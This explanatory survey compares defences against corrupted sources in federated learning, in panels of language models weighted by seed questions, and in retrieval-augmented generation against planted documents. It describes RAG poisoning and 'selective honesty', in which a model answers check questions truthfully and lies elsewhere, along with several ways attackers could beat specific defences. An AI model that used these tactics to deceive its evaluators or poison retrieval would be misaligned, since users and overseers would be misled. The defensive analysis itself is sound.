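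Xiao and colleagues tested BR-DRAG with 40 clients, ten of which took part in each round. When 30% of the clients were malicious and reversed their updates, BR-DRAG's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13.4% higher than FLTrust's in one setting and 9.8% higher in another. It also kept learning when 60% of the clients were malicious, while two methods based on the geometric median deteriorated badly. BR-DRAG was more stable than the other methods against attackers who kept their updates about as close to honest updates as honest updates were to each other.

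The comparison with FLTrust needs some caution because the formula Xiao and colleagues give for it differs from the original. Their formula keeps the length of each client's update but replaces its direction with the server's, while the original keeps the client's direction and uses the server's length. A method that only moves in the server's direction can learn little from the clients beyond what the root dataset already contains.

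In a second comparison, they replaced BR-DRAG's correction with FLTrust's trust weights and kept everything else the same. BR-DRAG did better again. This version of FLTrust uses the right directions and lengths but divides the weighted sum by the number of clients, whereas the original divides by the sum of the weights. In the four-client example, dividing by the number of clients would shorten the combined update from 0.71 to 0.25. Some of BR-DRAG's advantage may therefore come from taking longer steps.

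For BR-DRAG, Xiao and colleagues also gave the server a larger root dataset, with 3,000 examples by default, 30 times as many as Cao and colleagues used. Accuracy fell when the root dataset was smaller, contained corrupted examples or was missing three classes. Even so, BR-DRAG with 5% corrupted root examples was about as accurate as their version of FLTrust with clean ones. The extra computation is modest. On the same hardware, the server's calculations in each round would take about one and a half times as long as a client's training, and servers are usually much faster than clients.

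### When a plain average can compete

All these methods need a root dataset. A rule such as the trimmed mean does not, but *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary weighted average can sometimes do better. The paper compares the weighted average with majority-dominant aggregators, which include the trimmed mean. A rule is majority-dominant if, whenever more than half of the sources are honest and all the honest sources report the same value, it must output that value.

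A majority-dominant rule can mistake an honest client with unusual data for a malicious one. Suppose exactly one of ten clients is malicious, and nine clients send 0 while one sends 1. If the malicious client sent the 1, the honest average is 0, and the rule has to output 0. If an honest client sent the 1, the honest average is 1/9, but the rule receives the same ten numbers, so it still outputs 0 and is wrong by about 0.11. The plain average is 0.1 in both cases, so it is wrong by 0.1 in the first and by about 0.01 in the second.

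The plain average is competitive here only because the malicious client sent a number no further from the rest than an honest client might have. A client that can send any number could ruin the average. Peng and colleagues therefore consider only label poisoning, in which malicious clients follow the training procedure but use false labels. On a social network, for example, some users might mark harmful posts as safe. For some common models, false labels can change an update only by a limited amount.

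The result also depends on two other conditions:

- Honest clients' data must be so unequal that their updates differ from one another about as much as the poisoned updates differ from the honest average.
- The clients must exchange models directly with their neighbours in a network, without a server, and the malicious share among some honest client's neighbours must be larger than in the whole network.

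Under these conditions, the error of the best majority-dominant rule grows with the square of the largest malicious share around any honest client, while the weighted average's error grows with the square of the malicious share in the whole network. In one of the test networks, one client in ten was malicious, but malicious clients made up a third of the inputs of some honest clients. The squares are 1/9 for the majority-dominant rule and 1/100 for the weighted average. The weighted average can also do better if the malicious clients' position cuts honest clients off from one another or leaves them with few connections.

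In the main experiments, one of ten clients was malicious, with its labels reversed so that a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8. When each client had only one kind of digit, the weighted average was consistently among the best methods. When all clients had similar data, most methods did about equally well in some networks, but majority-dominant rules did better in the network where the malicious client supplied a third of some clients' inputs. Two of those rules were also the most accurate in one network where the clients' data were only somewhat unequal.

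When a server receives every update, the malicious share doesn't vary from node to node, so the weighted average loses the advantage it had in those networks. It also doesn't solve the problem of a malicious majority. Its error grows with the square of the malicious share, so the error at 60% would be 36 times the error at 10%, even if the attackers only used false labels.

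## Panels of language models scored on questions with known answers

FLTrust needs a small dataset that the company knows is clean. A company that puts each question to several language models can use such data more directly, by asking the models questions whose answers it already knows and giving more weight to the models that do well. Roger Cooke published a method of this kind for human experts in 1991. Analysts use it when they have to rely on expert judgment because data are scarce or a question concerns the future.

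### How Cooke weighted human experts

In Cooke's method, known as the Classical Model, experts first answer anchor questions, called seed questions, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't. Each question asks for a number, and an expert usually gives three values. The expert thinks the true number has a 5% chance of being below the first value, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. If the expert judges these chances well, about 5% of the true numbers will be below the first value, 45% in each of the two ranges between the values and 5% above the third.

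*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) explains that an expert's calibration score is the p-value of a test of the hypothesis that the expert is well calibrated. This is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With 20 seed questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.00014. The second expert is overconfident, because ten true numbers fell outside the expert's ranges when only two should have.

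A second score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges, because the analyst learns little from a very wide range. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, then uses these weights to average the experts' forecasts.

There is some evidence that the scores measure expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment by Cooke and Goossens in which teachers at a technical institute scored better than their students on technical items. Cooke and Goossens also compared the method with equal weighting, but they used the same seed questions and the same product of scores to set the weights and to judge the results, which may have favoured the method.

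The calibration score also treats the seed questions as independent. If 10 of the 20 questions concern sales in a year with an unexpected recession, a well-calibrated expert could get a very low score for missing that one event. Critics also object that the score isn't a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report what they really believe.

### Scoring a model's probabilities

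Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted the method to multiple-choice questions. They ask each language model for a probability for every option, and replace Cooke's two scores with a single log score, which is a proper scoring rule. If a subject has N seed questions and the model gave the correct answers the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its score in that subject is

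s = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A softmax then turns the scores into weights. A model with score s gets the weight exp(τs) divided by the sum of exp(τs) over all the models, where τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best scores. The panel's answer is the option with the highest weighted average probability.

Zheng and Zhang normally set τ to 1. Each model's weight is then proportional to exp(s), the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. A model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 80% gets twice the weight of one that always gives it 40%.

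Confident errors lower a model's score the most because the logarithm falls steeply near zero. A model loses 0.69 points on a question if it gives the correct answer a probability of 50%, 2.3 points at 10%, 4.6 at 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%. Raising that probability from 90% to 99% adds less than 0.1 points.

Suppose two models each answer nine of ten seed questions correctly. The cautious model assigns the correct option a probability of 80% on each of those nine questions and 10% on the one it gets wrong. The confident model assigns 98% and 0.1%. The geometric means of these probabilities over the ten questions are 0.65 and 0.49, so the cautious model gets 57% of the weight, although the two are equally accurate. Assigning a probability of exactly zero to even one correct option would reduce a model's weight to zero, so Zheng and Zhang replace very small probabilities with a small constant.

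### Small differences among real models

The researchers used two public collections of exam questions, MMLU, with four options per question, and the harder MMLU-Pro, with up to ten. They used 20% of the questions in each subject as seed questions to set the weights, and tested the panels on the rest. One panel had three strong models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4. A second panel added four more models, most of them weaker. The table gives the models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

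| Method | Three strong models | Seven mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 87.77% | 87.97% |
| Majority vote | 86.99% | 84.22% |
| Equal averaging | 86.02% | 83.81% |
| One global weight per model | 86.86% | 86.99% |
| Accuracy weights by subject | 86.45% | 85.30% |
| Cooke weights by subject | 88.03% | 87.78% |

With three strong models, the methods differed by only about two percentage points. On MMLU they differed even less, and a majority vote was the most accurate at 94.19%. Weights mattered more in the mixed panel, where the weaker models made voting less accurate, but the best single model still did as well on MMLU-Pro as all seven combined using Cooke weights. A company that cares only about accuracy could use its seed questions to pick one model.

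Combining the models did reduce confident mistakes. In the mixed panel, the best single model gave a wrong answer with more than 70% confidence on 3.29% of MMLU-Pro questions. The rate was 1.82% with Cooke weights and 1.76% with equal averaging, so most of the benefit seems to come from averaging probabilities rather than from the weights.

### Three real models and five synthetic experts

Zheng and Zhang then added synthetic experts designed to give bad answers. Some answered at random, some were confidently wrong, and others always picked the same option. As their number grew, majority voting got much worse, while Cooke weights held up best. Giving each model one weight for all subjects worked almost as well, because the added experts were bad at every subject.

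A harder test combined the three real models with five corrupted synthetic experts, which made up 62.5% of the panel. These experts were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. Accuracy on economics questions was as follows.

| Method | Accuracy on economics |
|---|---|
| Equal averaging | 67.41% |
| Majority vote | 71.56% |
| One global weight per expert | 84.74% |
| Accuracy weights by subject | 85.78% |
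| Cooke weights by subject | 88.89% |

Zheng and Zhang don't report whether the corrupted experts all gave the same wrong answer to each question. If all five had, they would have outvoted the three real models on every economics question, and majority voting would have been right almost 0% of the time. Either their errors were scattered, or fewer than five of them targeted economics. A caption in the paper's appendix mentions a single corrupted economics expert, so the panel's make-up is unclear. Scattered errors could produce a figure like 71.56%. If five experts each choose at random among nine wrong options, three correct votes win outright about 90% of the time, and accuracy would be lower than that because the real models won't always be unanimous.

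The test therefore probably overstates how well majority voting would do against a coordinated attack. Coordination should affect Cooke weights much less. The three real models' average log scores on MMLU-Pro correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 0.55, 0.46 and 0.32 for the correct answer. An expert that puts 95% on a wrong answer and splits the rest evenly among the nine other options gives the correct answer 0.56%. Five such experts would together hold only about 2% of the weight, even if they always agreed.

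Corrupted experts could do better by being less confident. Suppose each one always assigns 10% probability to the correct answer and 90% to the same wrong answer. Each then has a geometric mean of 0.10, and twenty of them would hold 60% of the weight and overrule the three models, even when all three were certain of the right answer. With τ = 1, an attacker who can add experts freely can therefore still outweigh the three models. Setting τ to 5 would cut the twenty experts' share to about 0.3%. Zheng and Zhang found that moderate values of τ helped, but that very large ones could reduce robustness by concentrating the weight on too few models.

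Some of the advantage of Cooke weights over accuracy weights may come from the log score's wider range. The accuracy weights seem to pass through the same softmax, and if so, an expert that is always right gets only 2.7 times the weight of one that is always wrong. A larger τ might have helped the accuracy weights too.

Across all subjects, answers chosen with Cooke weights were correct 97.36% of the time, far above the 88% that the three real models achieved together in the earlier test, so the corrupted experts must have supplied many correct answers on other subjects. Weighting by subject is meant to use experts where they are reliable, but real attackers may know less.

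### How many seed questions are enough

In the mixed panel on MMLU-Pro, Cooke weights improved from 85.85% accuracy with five seed questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty. A single global weight per model rose only from 86.52% to 86.78%. The global weight was more accurate with five questions per subject because it pools the questions from every subject. Accuracy weights stayed at around 85.1% throughout.

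A standard calculation shows how many anchors are enough to score M sources separately. If a source answers k independent anchors, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by γ or more to 2exp(−2kγ²). With M sources, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most M times as large. To keep that risk below δ, it is enough to have

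k ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2γ²).

For five sources, a margin of 0.2 and a risk of 5%, this gives ln(200)/0.08, or 67 anchors after rounding up. All five sources can answer the same 67 questions. The margin is wide enough to distinguish a source that is right 90% of the time, which will score above 70%, from one that is right less than half the time, which will score below 70%.

Halving the margin to 0.1 raises the number of anchors needed to 265. Adding sources raises it much less, since 50 sources need only 96 at the original margin. But if each topic has separate weights, five sources and ten topics require 50 estimates, so each topic needs 96 anchors and the company needs 960 in total.

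This is far more than in crowd labelling, where one known answer can be enough to identify which of the mirror solutions is correct, partly because the formula covers the worst case. If we knew that every source was right either 90% or 10% of the time, five known answers would give us about a 96% chance of sorting five sources correctly.

Companies that pay crowd workers often use fewer control questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb for estimation tasks, such as guessing a product's price: the number of control questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so a worker who provides 400 labels would get 20. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers with ten control questions each and found that selecting fewer than ten workers could be more accurate than using as many as the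 budget allowed. Its selection rule penalised workers whose reliability was uncertain, and all the methods improved with more control questions.

### When the weights are slightly wrong

Even honest sources will have slightly wrong weights, because a limited number of anchors can only estimate their accuracy. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) starts from an older result that the log-odds weights from the earlier cases are optimal if sources are independent and their accuracies are known. Using estimated accuracies instead can cause serious errors. A source that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of answering all ten anchors correctly. If it does, its estimated accuracy is 100%, its log-odds weight is infinite, and it decides every question alone. *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation* (2023) suggests a linear version of the weights for this situation.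 Zheng and Zhang's weights avoid the problem because a geometric mean of probabilities can't exceed 1.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* that small errors do limited harm if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that sources with an estimated accuracy of 70%, for example, are right 70% of the time on average. The accuracy that a company calculates for the weighted vote from unbiased estimates equals, on average, the accuracy it actually gets. Individual estimates can be far off as long as the errors cancel out.

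A simple count of correct answers doesn't meet this condition, because sources with perfect scores are usually a little lucky. If every accuracy between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, a source that answers all ten anchors correctly has an expected accuracy of 11/12, or 92%, and a finite log-odds weight of 2.4.

Bai and colleagues also put an upper limit on how much accuracy the company loses by not knowing the sources' true accuracies. In one of their examples, four sources have estimated accuracies of 80%, 75%, 70% and 60%, which gives the weighted vote an accuracy of 84.5%. If each source's true accuracy is within five percentage points of its estimate, knowing the true accuracies would improve the vote by at most five points. Their simulations suggest that the real loss is usually smaller and barely depends on the number of sources.

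Their numerical results also suggest that overestimating a source does more harm than underestimating it. They ignore sources whose estimated accuracy is below one half instead of reversing their votes, because a malicious source that expected a reversal could push the panel towards a wrong answer by telling the truth.

### Selective honesty

These guarantees assume that a source answers anchors the same way it answers other questions. A corrupted source can instead answer truthfully on questions that look like checks and falsely on the rest. Its estimated accuracy is then systematically too high, so the errors no longer cancel out.

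The easiest case to detect is a source that lies on a random 10% of questions and answers the rest correctly. Its chance of answering all 20 hidden anchors correctly is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. With 67 anchors, the chance is less than 0.1%. A 95% chance of catching at least one lie requires 29 anchors if the source lies on 10% of questions and 299 if it lies on 1%.

Honest sources make mistakes too, so one wrong answer doesn't prove dishonesty. Suppose honest sources are right 90% of the time, and a corrupted source has the same ability but lies on a random 10% of questions, which lowers its accuracy to 81%. To reliably tell it apart from honest sources, we would need to estimate each source's accuracy to within 4.5 percentage points, which takes about 1,300 anchors by the formula for five sources. A pass mark is much less strict. If the pass mark is 70% on 20 anchors, a source with 80% accuracy passes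 91% of the time.

A source that lies at random does limited damage because most of its answers are still useful. Adding more questions with known answers can't catch a source that recognises those questions and answers them truthfully, or one that lies only on topics they don't cover.

In Zheng and Zhang's test, the method found the corrupted experts only because it had seed questions on economics. Suppose the seed questions had covered every subject except economics, and each of the five corrupted experts had given the correct answers a probability of 95%. Their geometric means would have been 0.95, compared with 0.55, 0.46 and 0.32 for the real models, and together they would have held 78% of the weight on economics questions. Equal weights would have given them only 62.5%, so scoring would have made the panel more vulnerable to them.

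### Hidden, refreshed and topic-matched anchors

Hiding the anchors makes it harder for a model to answer honestly only on them. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes placing control questions at random positions among ordinary ones, so that workers don't know where they are. For language models, the anchors should also have the same format and instructions as the company's normal questions. Public benchmarks such as MMLU are a poor source of anchors because an attacker could program a model to answer those questions honestly.

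Workers can learn to recognize hidden anchors if the company reuses them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* notes this risk for control questions drawn repeatedly from a small pool. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that the checks are also vulnerable to collusion. For example, if several workers compare their questions, they can infer that a question many of them received is probably a test.

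The company can keep replacing its anchors, but each new one needs a reliable answer. *SemStyle* (2018) used crowd workers on the platform CrowdFlower to rate image captions. Workers had to get at least 70% of the hidden known-answer questions right, and the platform never gave the same worker such a question twice. The supply of these questions therefore limited how much work each person could do, so the researchers added questions on which all three annotators had agreed. This saves money, but it is risky when sources may be corrupted, because three coordinated annotators could turn a false answer into an anchor.

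Another approach is to create new control questions by editing examples with known answers so that the answers change predictably. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* describes a system that does this, with people checking which edits to use. This approach needs less expert time, but an attacker might learn to recognise the edits.

Matching the anchors to the company's topics prevents a source from lying safely about a whole subject, but a source could still tell the truth about economics in general and lie about one company. If an expert takes ten minutes to answer an anchor, the 960 anchors for ten topics would take 160 hours, so replacing them every month would be almost a full-time job. When the sources are people, their time matters too. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that more seed questions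 improve the estimates in Cooke's method, but that experts need time to answer them.

The company can also pick its anchors at random from its real questions after the sources have answered, as the manager does with crowd ratings. The sample then covers each topic in proportion to its share of the work. But the company can't set the weights until a trusted expert has answered these questions, which may be hard, since it would have little reason to consult a panel about easy ones. Random checks are also likely to miss rare lies. If a source lies on one question in a thousand, 67 checks have a 6.5% chance of including a lie.

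### Learning whom to trust from earlier answers

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can judge other models without a list of correct answers. The model sees how four peers answered five earlier questions, and then their answers to a new one. In the adversarial version, one peer is always right and the other three are always wrong.

The sample history in the paper doesn't include the correct answers, so the model has to judge the peers by its own knowledge. It doesn't need to be able to answer every question, since a peer that is right on the few questions the model can answer will stand out. But these judgments are only as reliable as the model's knowledge.

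In earlier experiments with two peers, small models made little use of the history. Zhou and colleagues tested this by reversing the peers' behaviour on the final question, so that the reliable peer was wrong and the unreliable one right. The accuracy of one small model with ordinary training fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics, which suggests that it was mostly judging the peers' current arguments. The researchers therefore split the task in two. The model first summarises each peer's reliability from the history alone, then answers the new question using this summary and the peers' new answers.

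With four peers, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro in the adversarial test to 96.7%, from 85.6% alone and 84.4% when it saw the peers' answers but not their history. In the sample questions, however, the three unreliable peers chose different wrong answers, so no wrong answer had a majority. The test sets were also small, with 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so each GPQA question is worth 2.5 percentage points.

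Models that knew less about the subject were worse at judging their peers. Zhou and colleagues found that on GPQA, the larger models they checked identified the reliable peer at least 85% of the time, while two small ones did so 40–53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Learned trust also made some models vulnerable to selective honesty. When the reliable peer gave a wrong answer to the final MMLU-Pro question, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 46.7%. GPT-5-mini's fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%, perhaps because it relied more on its own reasoning. When all the peers were wrong on a GPQA question, Gemini 3 Flash was right 47.5% of the time with the history summary and 72.5% without history. Adding its own independent answer to the history summary raised its accuracy from 47.5% to 55%.

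### Checking the answer as well as the source

Yuchen Zhang's *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) studies a similar problem in computer security. Three detection programs classify network traffic as harmless or as one of five types of attack, and a fourth can only report that something is unusual. A language model combines their reports. Zhang changed the reports of up to three of the four programs so that they supported the same false label, usually by presenting an attack as harmless. Unlike the peers in Zhou and colleagues' sample questions, the corrupted programs were fully coordinated.

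The table shows accuracy when each program was tampered with at random times or throughout a block of traffic. It gives a range where results differ between these cases or between language models.

| Method | One program corrupted | Three programs corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71–72% | 0% |
| Dawid–Skene | 87–100% | 0% |
| Weights from earlier labelled data | 98% | 7% |
| Language model alone | 50–72% | 0–8% |
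| Language model with independent check | 100% | 84–88% |

The third row is the most relevant to scoring on known answers. Zhang measured each program's reliability on labelled traffic before tampering with it. The measurements were correct at the time, but some programs that received high weights were later corrupted. Items with known answers therefore have to be recent as well as hidden, because a source can earn a good record and then become corrupted.

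The language models mostly went by how many programs agreed. When they accepted the false label, 95% of their explanations cited that number. Asking them to reason step by step didn't solve the problem, and none exceeded 13% when three programs were corrupted. These were small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Zhang notes that larger ones may weigh the evidence differently.

The independent check compares the raw features of the traffic, such as its timing and size, with labelled examples of each type, without using the programs' reports. For a proposed label, it divides the distance to the nearest example of any other type by the distance to the nearest example of the proposed type. A result above 1 supports the label. If the programs disagree enough, or the check contradicts their most common answer, the language model is given the check's result and chooses the label.

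Checking the current answer rather than the source's past record protects against sources that change their behaviour. But the result depends on how the check is used in the decision. When Zhang added it as a fifth voter alongside the weighted programs, the other votes could still overrule it, so accuracy with three corrupted programs was only 53–54%.

The check alone was right on all the test traffic, so a company in this experiment would have done best to ignore the programs. Zhang therefore made the check less reliable by giving between 5% and 30% of its reference examples false labels, which reduced its accuracy to between 90% and 59%. With three corrupted programs, the language model with the check was then right 81% to 52% of the time, and the fifth-voter method 27% to 7%. When at most one program was corrupted, the fifth-voter method stayed at 98% or above, because the honest programs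 could outvote the check's mistakes. The language model with the check was only about as accurate as the check itself. The better design therefore depends on whether most of the programs are honest, which a company may not know.

An attacker could also target the check by disguising the traffic itself. Three of the four programs use the same raw features, so the disguise could cause errors in both those programs and the check.

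## Answering from retrieved documents when most of them are planted

Zhang's experiment always used the same four detection programs. A language model that answers from web pages gets different documents for every question, so an attacker only needs planted pages to outnumber honest ones among the few that reach the model.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question from documents selected by a search program called the retriever. The retriever converts the question and every document into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts about similar things. It then selects the documents that best match the question, usually no more than 20. Search assistants such as Google's AI Overviews use RAG because a model's training data are incomplete and go out of date.

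### How five pages in a million become a majority

Suppose a retriever searches a million web pages for the closing time of one pharmacy. Only three honest pages list it, and an attacker publishes five pages with a false time. The planted pages score 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.86 and 0.78 for similarity to the question, the honest ones score 0.88, 0.81 and 0.79, and all other pages score below 0.78. If the retriever takes the top five, it gets four planted pages and one honest one.

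Honest pages make up 99.9995% of all the pages but 20% of those retrieved, because the retriever selects pages for relevance and the attacker wrote the planted ones to be relevant to this question. If the retriever picked five pages at random, the chance of getting at least four planted ones would be less than one in 10²¹.

Retrieving more pages wouldn't solve the problem here. The top ten would include all five planted pages, all three honest ones and two that don't mention the closing time. Honest pages can form a majority only if enough of them address the question.

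An attacker may not need a majority, because a language model that reads all the documents together doesn't simply count them. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested three small language models with one planted document among ten. In one type of attack, the undefended models gave the attacker's answer to between 32% and 61% of questions.

### Checking websites against one another

One way to find reliable documents is to check the track record of the website that published them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes RA-RAG (Reliability-Aware RAG), which estimates each source's reliability without human fact-checkers. For each source, the language model answers a set of test questions using only that source's documents, or outputs "I don't know". RA-RAG then applies the reweighting loop to these answers.

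RA-RAG gives each source a weight of Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources and w is the share of provisional answers that the source matches. With nine sources, one that matches 90% of the answers gets a weight of 7.1, and one that matches a ninth of them gets zero. To answer a new question, RA-RAG checks the sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant documents, then takes a weighted vote among those four.

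Hwang and colleagues tested this with nine artificial sources, using 200 questions to estimate reliability and 1,400 to measure accuracy. Honest sources gave true information 90% of the time and corrupted ones 10% of the time, and each source covered about 60% of the questions. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. The last column shows the accuracy of a vote that uses the sources' true reliabilities.

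| Corrupted sources, out of nine | Majority vote | RA-RAG | Known reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did as well as a system that knew the true reliabilities, even with seven corrupted sources out of nine. Much of the remaining loss came from missing information, since there was a 16% chance that neither honest source covered a given question. Standard RAG, which doesn't distinguish between sources, got 29.4% right in that case, barely more than the 25.3% the language model got without documents.

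However, each corrupted source gave a false answer chosen independently at random from nine possibilities. With seven corrupted sources, the true answer averaged 1.5 votes per question, while each false answer averaged about 0.4, so the loop usually started from the right answer. If all seven had given the same false answer, it would have received about 3.8 votes, and the loop would have raised the corrupted sources' weights.

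Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a social media account by checking their claims against Google News results. The estimates were 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, compared with 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8% according to fact-checkers and the researchers' own checks. This worked because reliable news about the claims was easy to find. The researchers say the method is harder to apply to specialised topics with few other sources, and that a reliable account could suddenly start spreading false information if it were hacked. A new website has no record, so the system's owner has to decide how much to trust it at first.

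### Scoring documents by similarity

Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, don't use the website's record. They score each document by how close its embedding is to those of the other documents retrieved for the same question. They assume that an unseen true document exists and that each retrieved document differs from it by an independent error. The expected squared distance between two documents is then the sum of their squared distances from the true one. If dᵢⱼ is the squared distance between documents i and j, the first document's squared distance from the truth is

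e₁ = (d₁₂ + d₁₃ − d₂₃) / 2,

and its credibility score is 1/e₁.

Suppose two of three documents are planted and almost identical, with a squared distance of 0.2 between them, and the honest document is at a squared distance of 5 from each. The estimated squared distance from the truth is then 0.1 for each planted document and 4.9 for the honest one, so each planted document gets 49 times the honest one's score. The planted documents are similar because they have the same author, but their similarity counts in the formula as evidence that both are accurate.

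CrEst can pass its scores to the language model as descriptions such as "high credibility", or use them to adjust the model's attention to each document. The descriptions raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small model, from 59.7% to 64.3% on Natural Questions and from 43% to 50% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from several documents. The results varied between models, and Gemma 7B's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 26.6% to 22.6%.

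Adila and colleagues also replaced the correct answer with another word of the same kind in 20% to 80% of the documents. They report that CrEst remained more accurate than InstructRAG, which asks the language model to reason about each document's relevance. Replacement words that differ between documents would be much easier to overcome than a single false answer shared by all of them.

The CrEst paper acknowledges that the method may give high scores to unreliable documents if more than half of the retrieved ones are unreliable. It describes this as rare, citing a 2016 analysis by Lioma and colleagues. But an average over ordinary searches is of little use for estimating how often this happens when an attacker has chosen the question.

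### Removing contradictions

Documents can be very similar and still disagree on the point that matters, such as whether a pharmacy closes at 6 p.m. or 8 p.m. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares answers instead of whole documents. The language model first answers the question from each document separately. A second program checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and ReliabilityRAG selects the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked search results. The language model then answers from the selected documents.

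Twenty documents can form about a million sets, which a computer can check quickly. For larger searches, Shen and colleagues repeatedly sample the documents, favoring more reliable ones, and combine the results.

If the program detects contradictions perfectly and fewer than half of the documents are planted, the selected set contains all the honest documents and no others. Honest answers agree with one another, and every planted answer contradicts every honest one. A contradiction-free set that includes a planted document therefore can't include any honest ones, so it must be smaller than the full honest set. If the program makes mistakes, the main guarantee applies only when at most a fifth of the documents are planted and the error rates are low enough. Under those conditions, the chance of selecting a planted document becomes very small as the number of documents grows.

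By the same reasoning, ReliabilityRAG keeps the planted documents when they are the majority and agree with one another. In the pharmacy example, the four planted pages form the largest set, so it removes the honest page. Search rank makes no difference here because it only breaks ties. With two planted pages and two honest ones, ReliabilityRAG would keep the pair that includes the highest-ranked page.

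Using rank as a measure of reliability could help more. Shen and colleagues argue that attackers find it harder to get pages into the top results because search engines have spent over two decades improving their defences. If the honest page had a reliability weight of 0.9 and the four planted pages had 0.1 each, a single draw in proportion to these weights would pick the honest page 69% of the time. But this method depends on how the search engine ranks websites, so a planted page that reached the top would benefit from the same weighting.

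Shen and colleagues report that ReliabilityRAG resisted attacks better than earlier methods and stayed accurate when there was no attack. They assume that only a small share of the retrieved documents is planted, because they think no defence could otherwise be both robust and accurate.

### Finding the centre of the documents

RAGSentinel also tries to measure what a document implies about the answer, but from a language model's internal numbers. A separate model processes the question alone and then with each document, and RAGSentinel calculates how each document changes these numbers. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds the geometric median of what remains. It keeps up to half of the documents, choosing those closest to the median and to their nearest neighbours.

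Quan and colleagues calculate this median from the retrieved documents themselves, and nobody has independently checked that it represents the truth. So although they call it a "global anchor", it isn't an anchor in the sense used here. If four of the five pharmacy pages produce the same change, the median equals that change.

When one of the ten documents was planted, the attacker's answer appeared 3–11% of the time with filtering and 24–65% of the time without a defence, across three datasets, three language models and three types of attack. Filtering also removed some useful documents. When there was no attack, it lowered the accuracy of one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA.

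Quan and colleagues then raised the number of planted documents to five out of ten. With two planted documents, attacks succeeded less than 14% of the time. With about four or more, the attacker's answer was more common than the correct one, and with five, accuracy on Natural Questions was 31%.

The proof helps explain why the method gets worse before half of the documents are planted. With k documents, p of them planted, it shows that the median can move by at most k/(k−2p) times the largest distance between honest documents. For k = 10, this factor is 1.25 with one planted document, 2.5 with three and 5 with four. The guarantee therefore needs honest documents to be closer together as the planted share rises, and it doesn't apply once that share reaches one half.

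*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for a central group of documents. In the main tests, it retrieves eight documents, forms all 56 possible groups of three and combines the embeddings in each group. It then picks the group whose surrounding region has to be enlarged least to include more than half of all the groups. The language model receives a weighted average of that group's embeddings instead of the documents' text.

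The guarantee limits how far the planted documents can move this centre, but it requires more than half of the groups to be clean, meaning they contain no planted document. When eight documents are put into groups of three, one planted document leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean. Two leave only 20 clean, so the guarantee no longer applies. With groups of three, the planted share has to stay below about 21% however many documents the retriever supplies, because a single planted document is enough to spoil a group.

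Tan and colleagues planted 20% of the documents and tested six language models on three datasets with four types of attack. The attacks succeeded 0–9% of the time. Fewer successful attacks didn't always mean more correct answers. In one test on HotpotQA, Mistral 7B gave the attacker's answer 3% of the time and the correct answer only 37% of the time. With RobustRAG, an earlier method that combines answers from separate documents, the model gave the attacker's answer 24% of the time and the correct answer 56% of the time.

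Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could defeat PRA-RAG by planting enough documents. They argue that this would be expensive and that even a person would struggle to answer from the resulting set of documents. However, the five pharmacy pages would cost little to publish, and a person who had seen the sign on the door would know they were wrong.

### Spreading human feedback

*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) uses this kind of outside knowledge. Its system, TrustPropRAG, links documents across the whole collection and spreads a small number of human ratings along the links, much as TrustRank spreads trust from hand-checked websites. Some of the links represent contradictions, unlike those in TrustRank.

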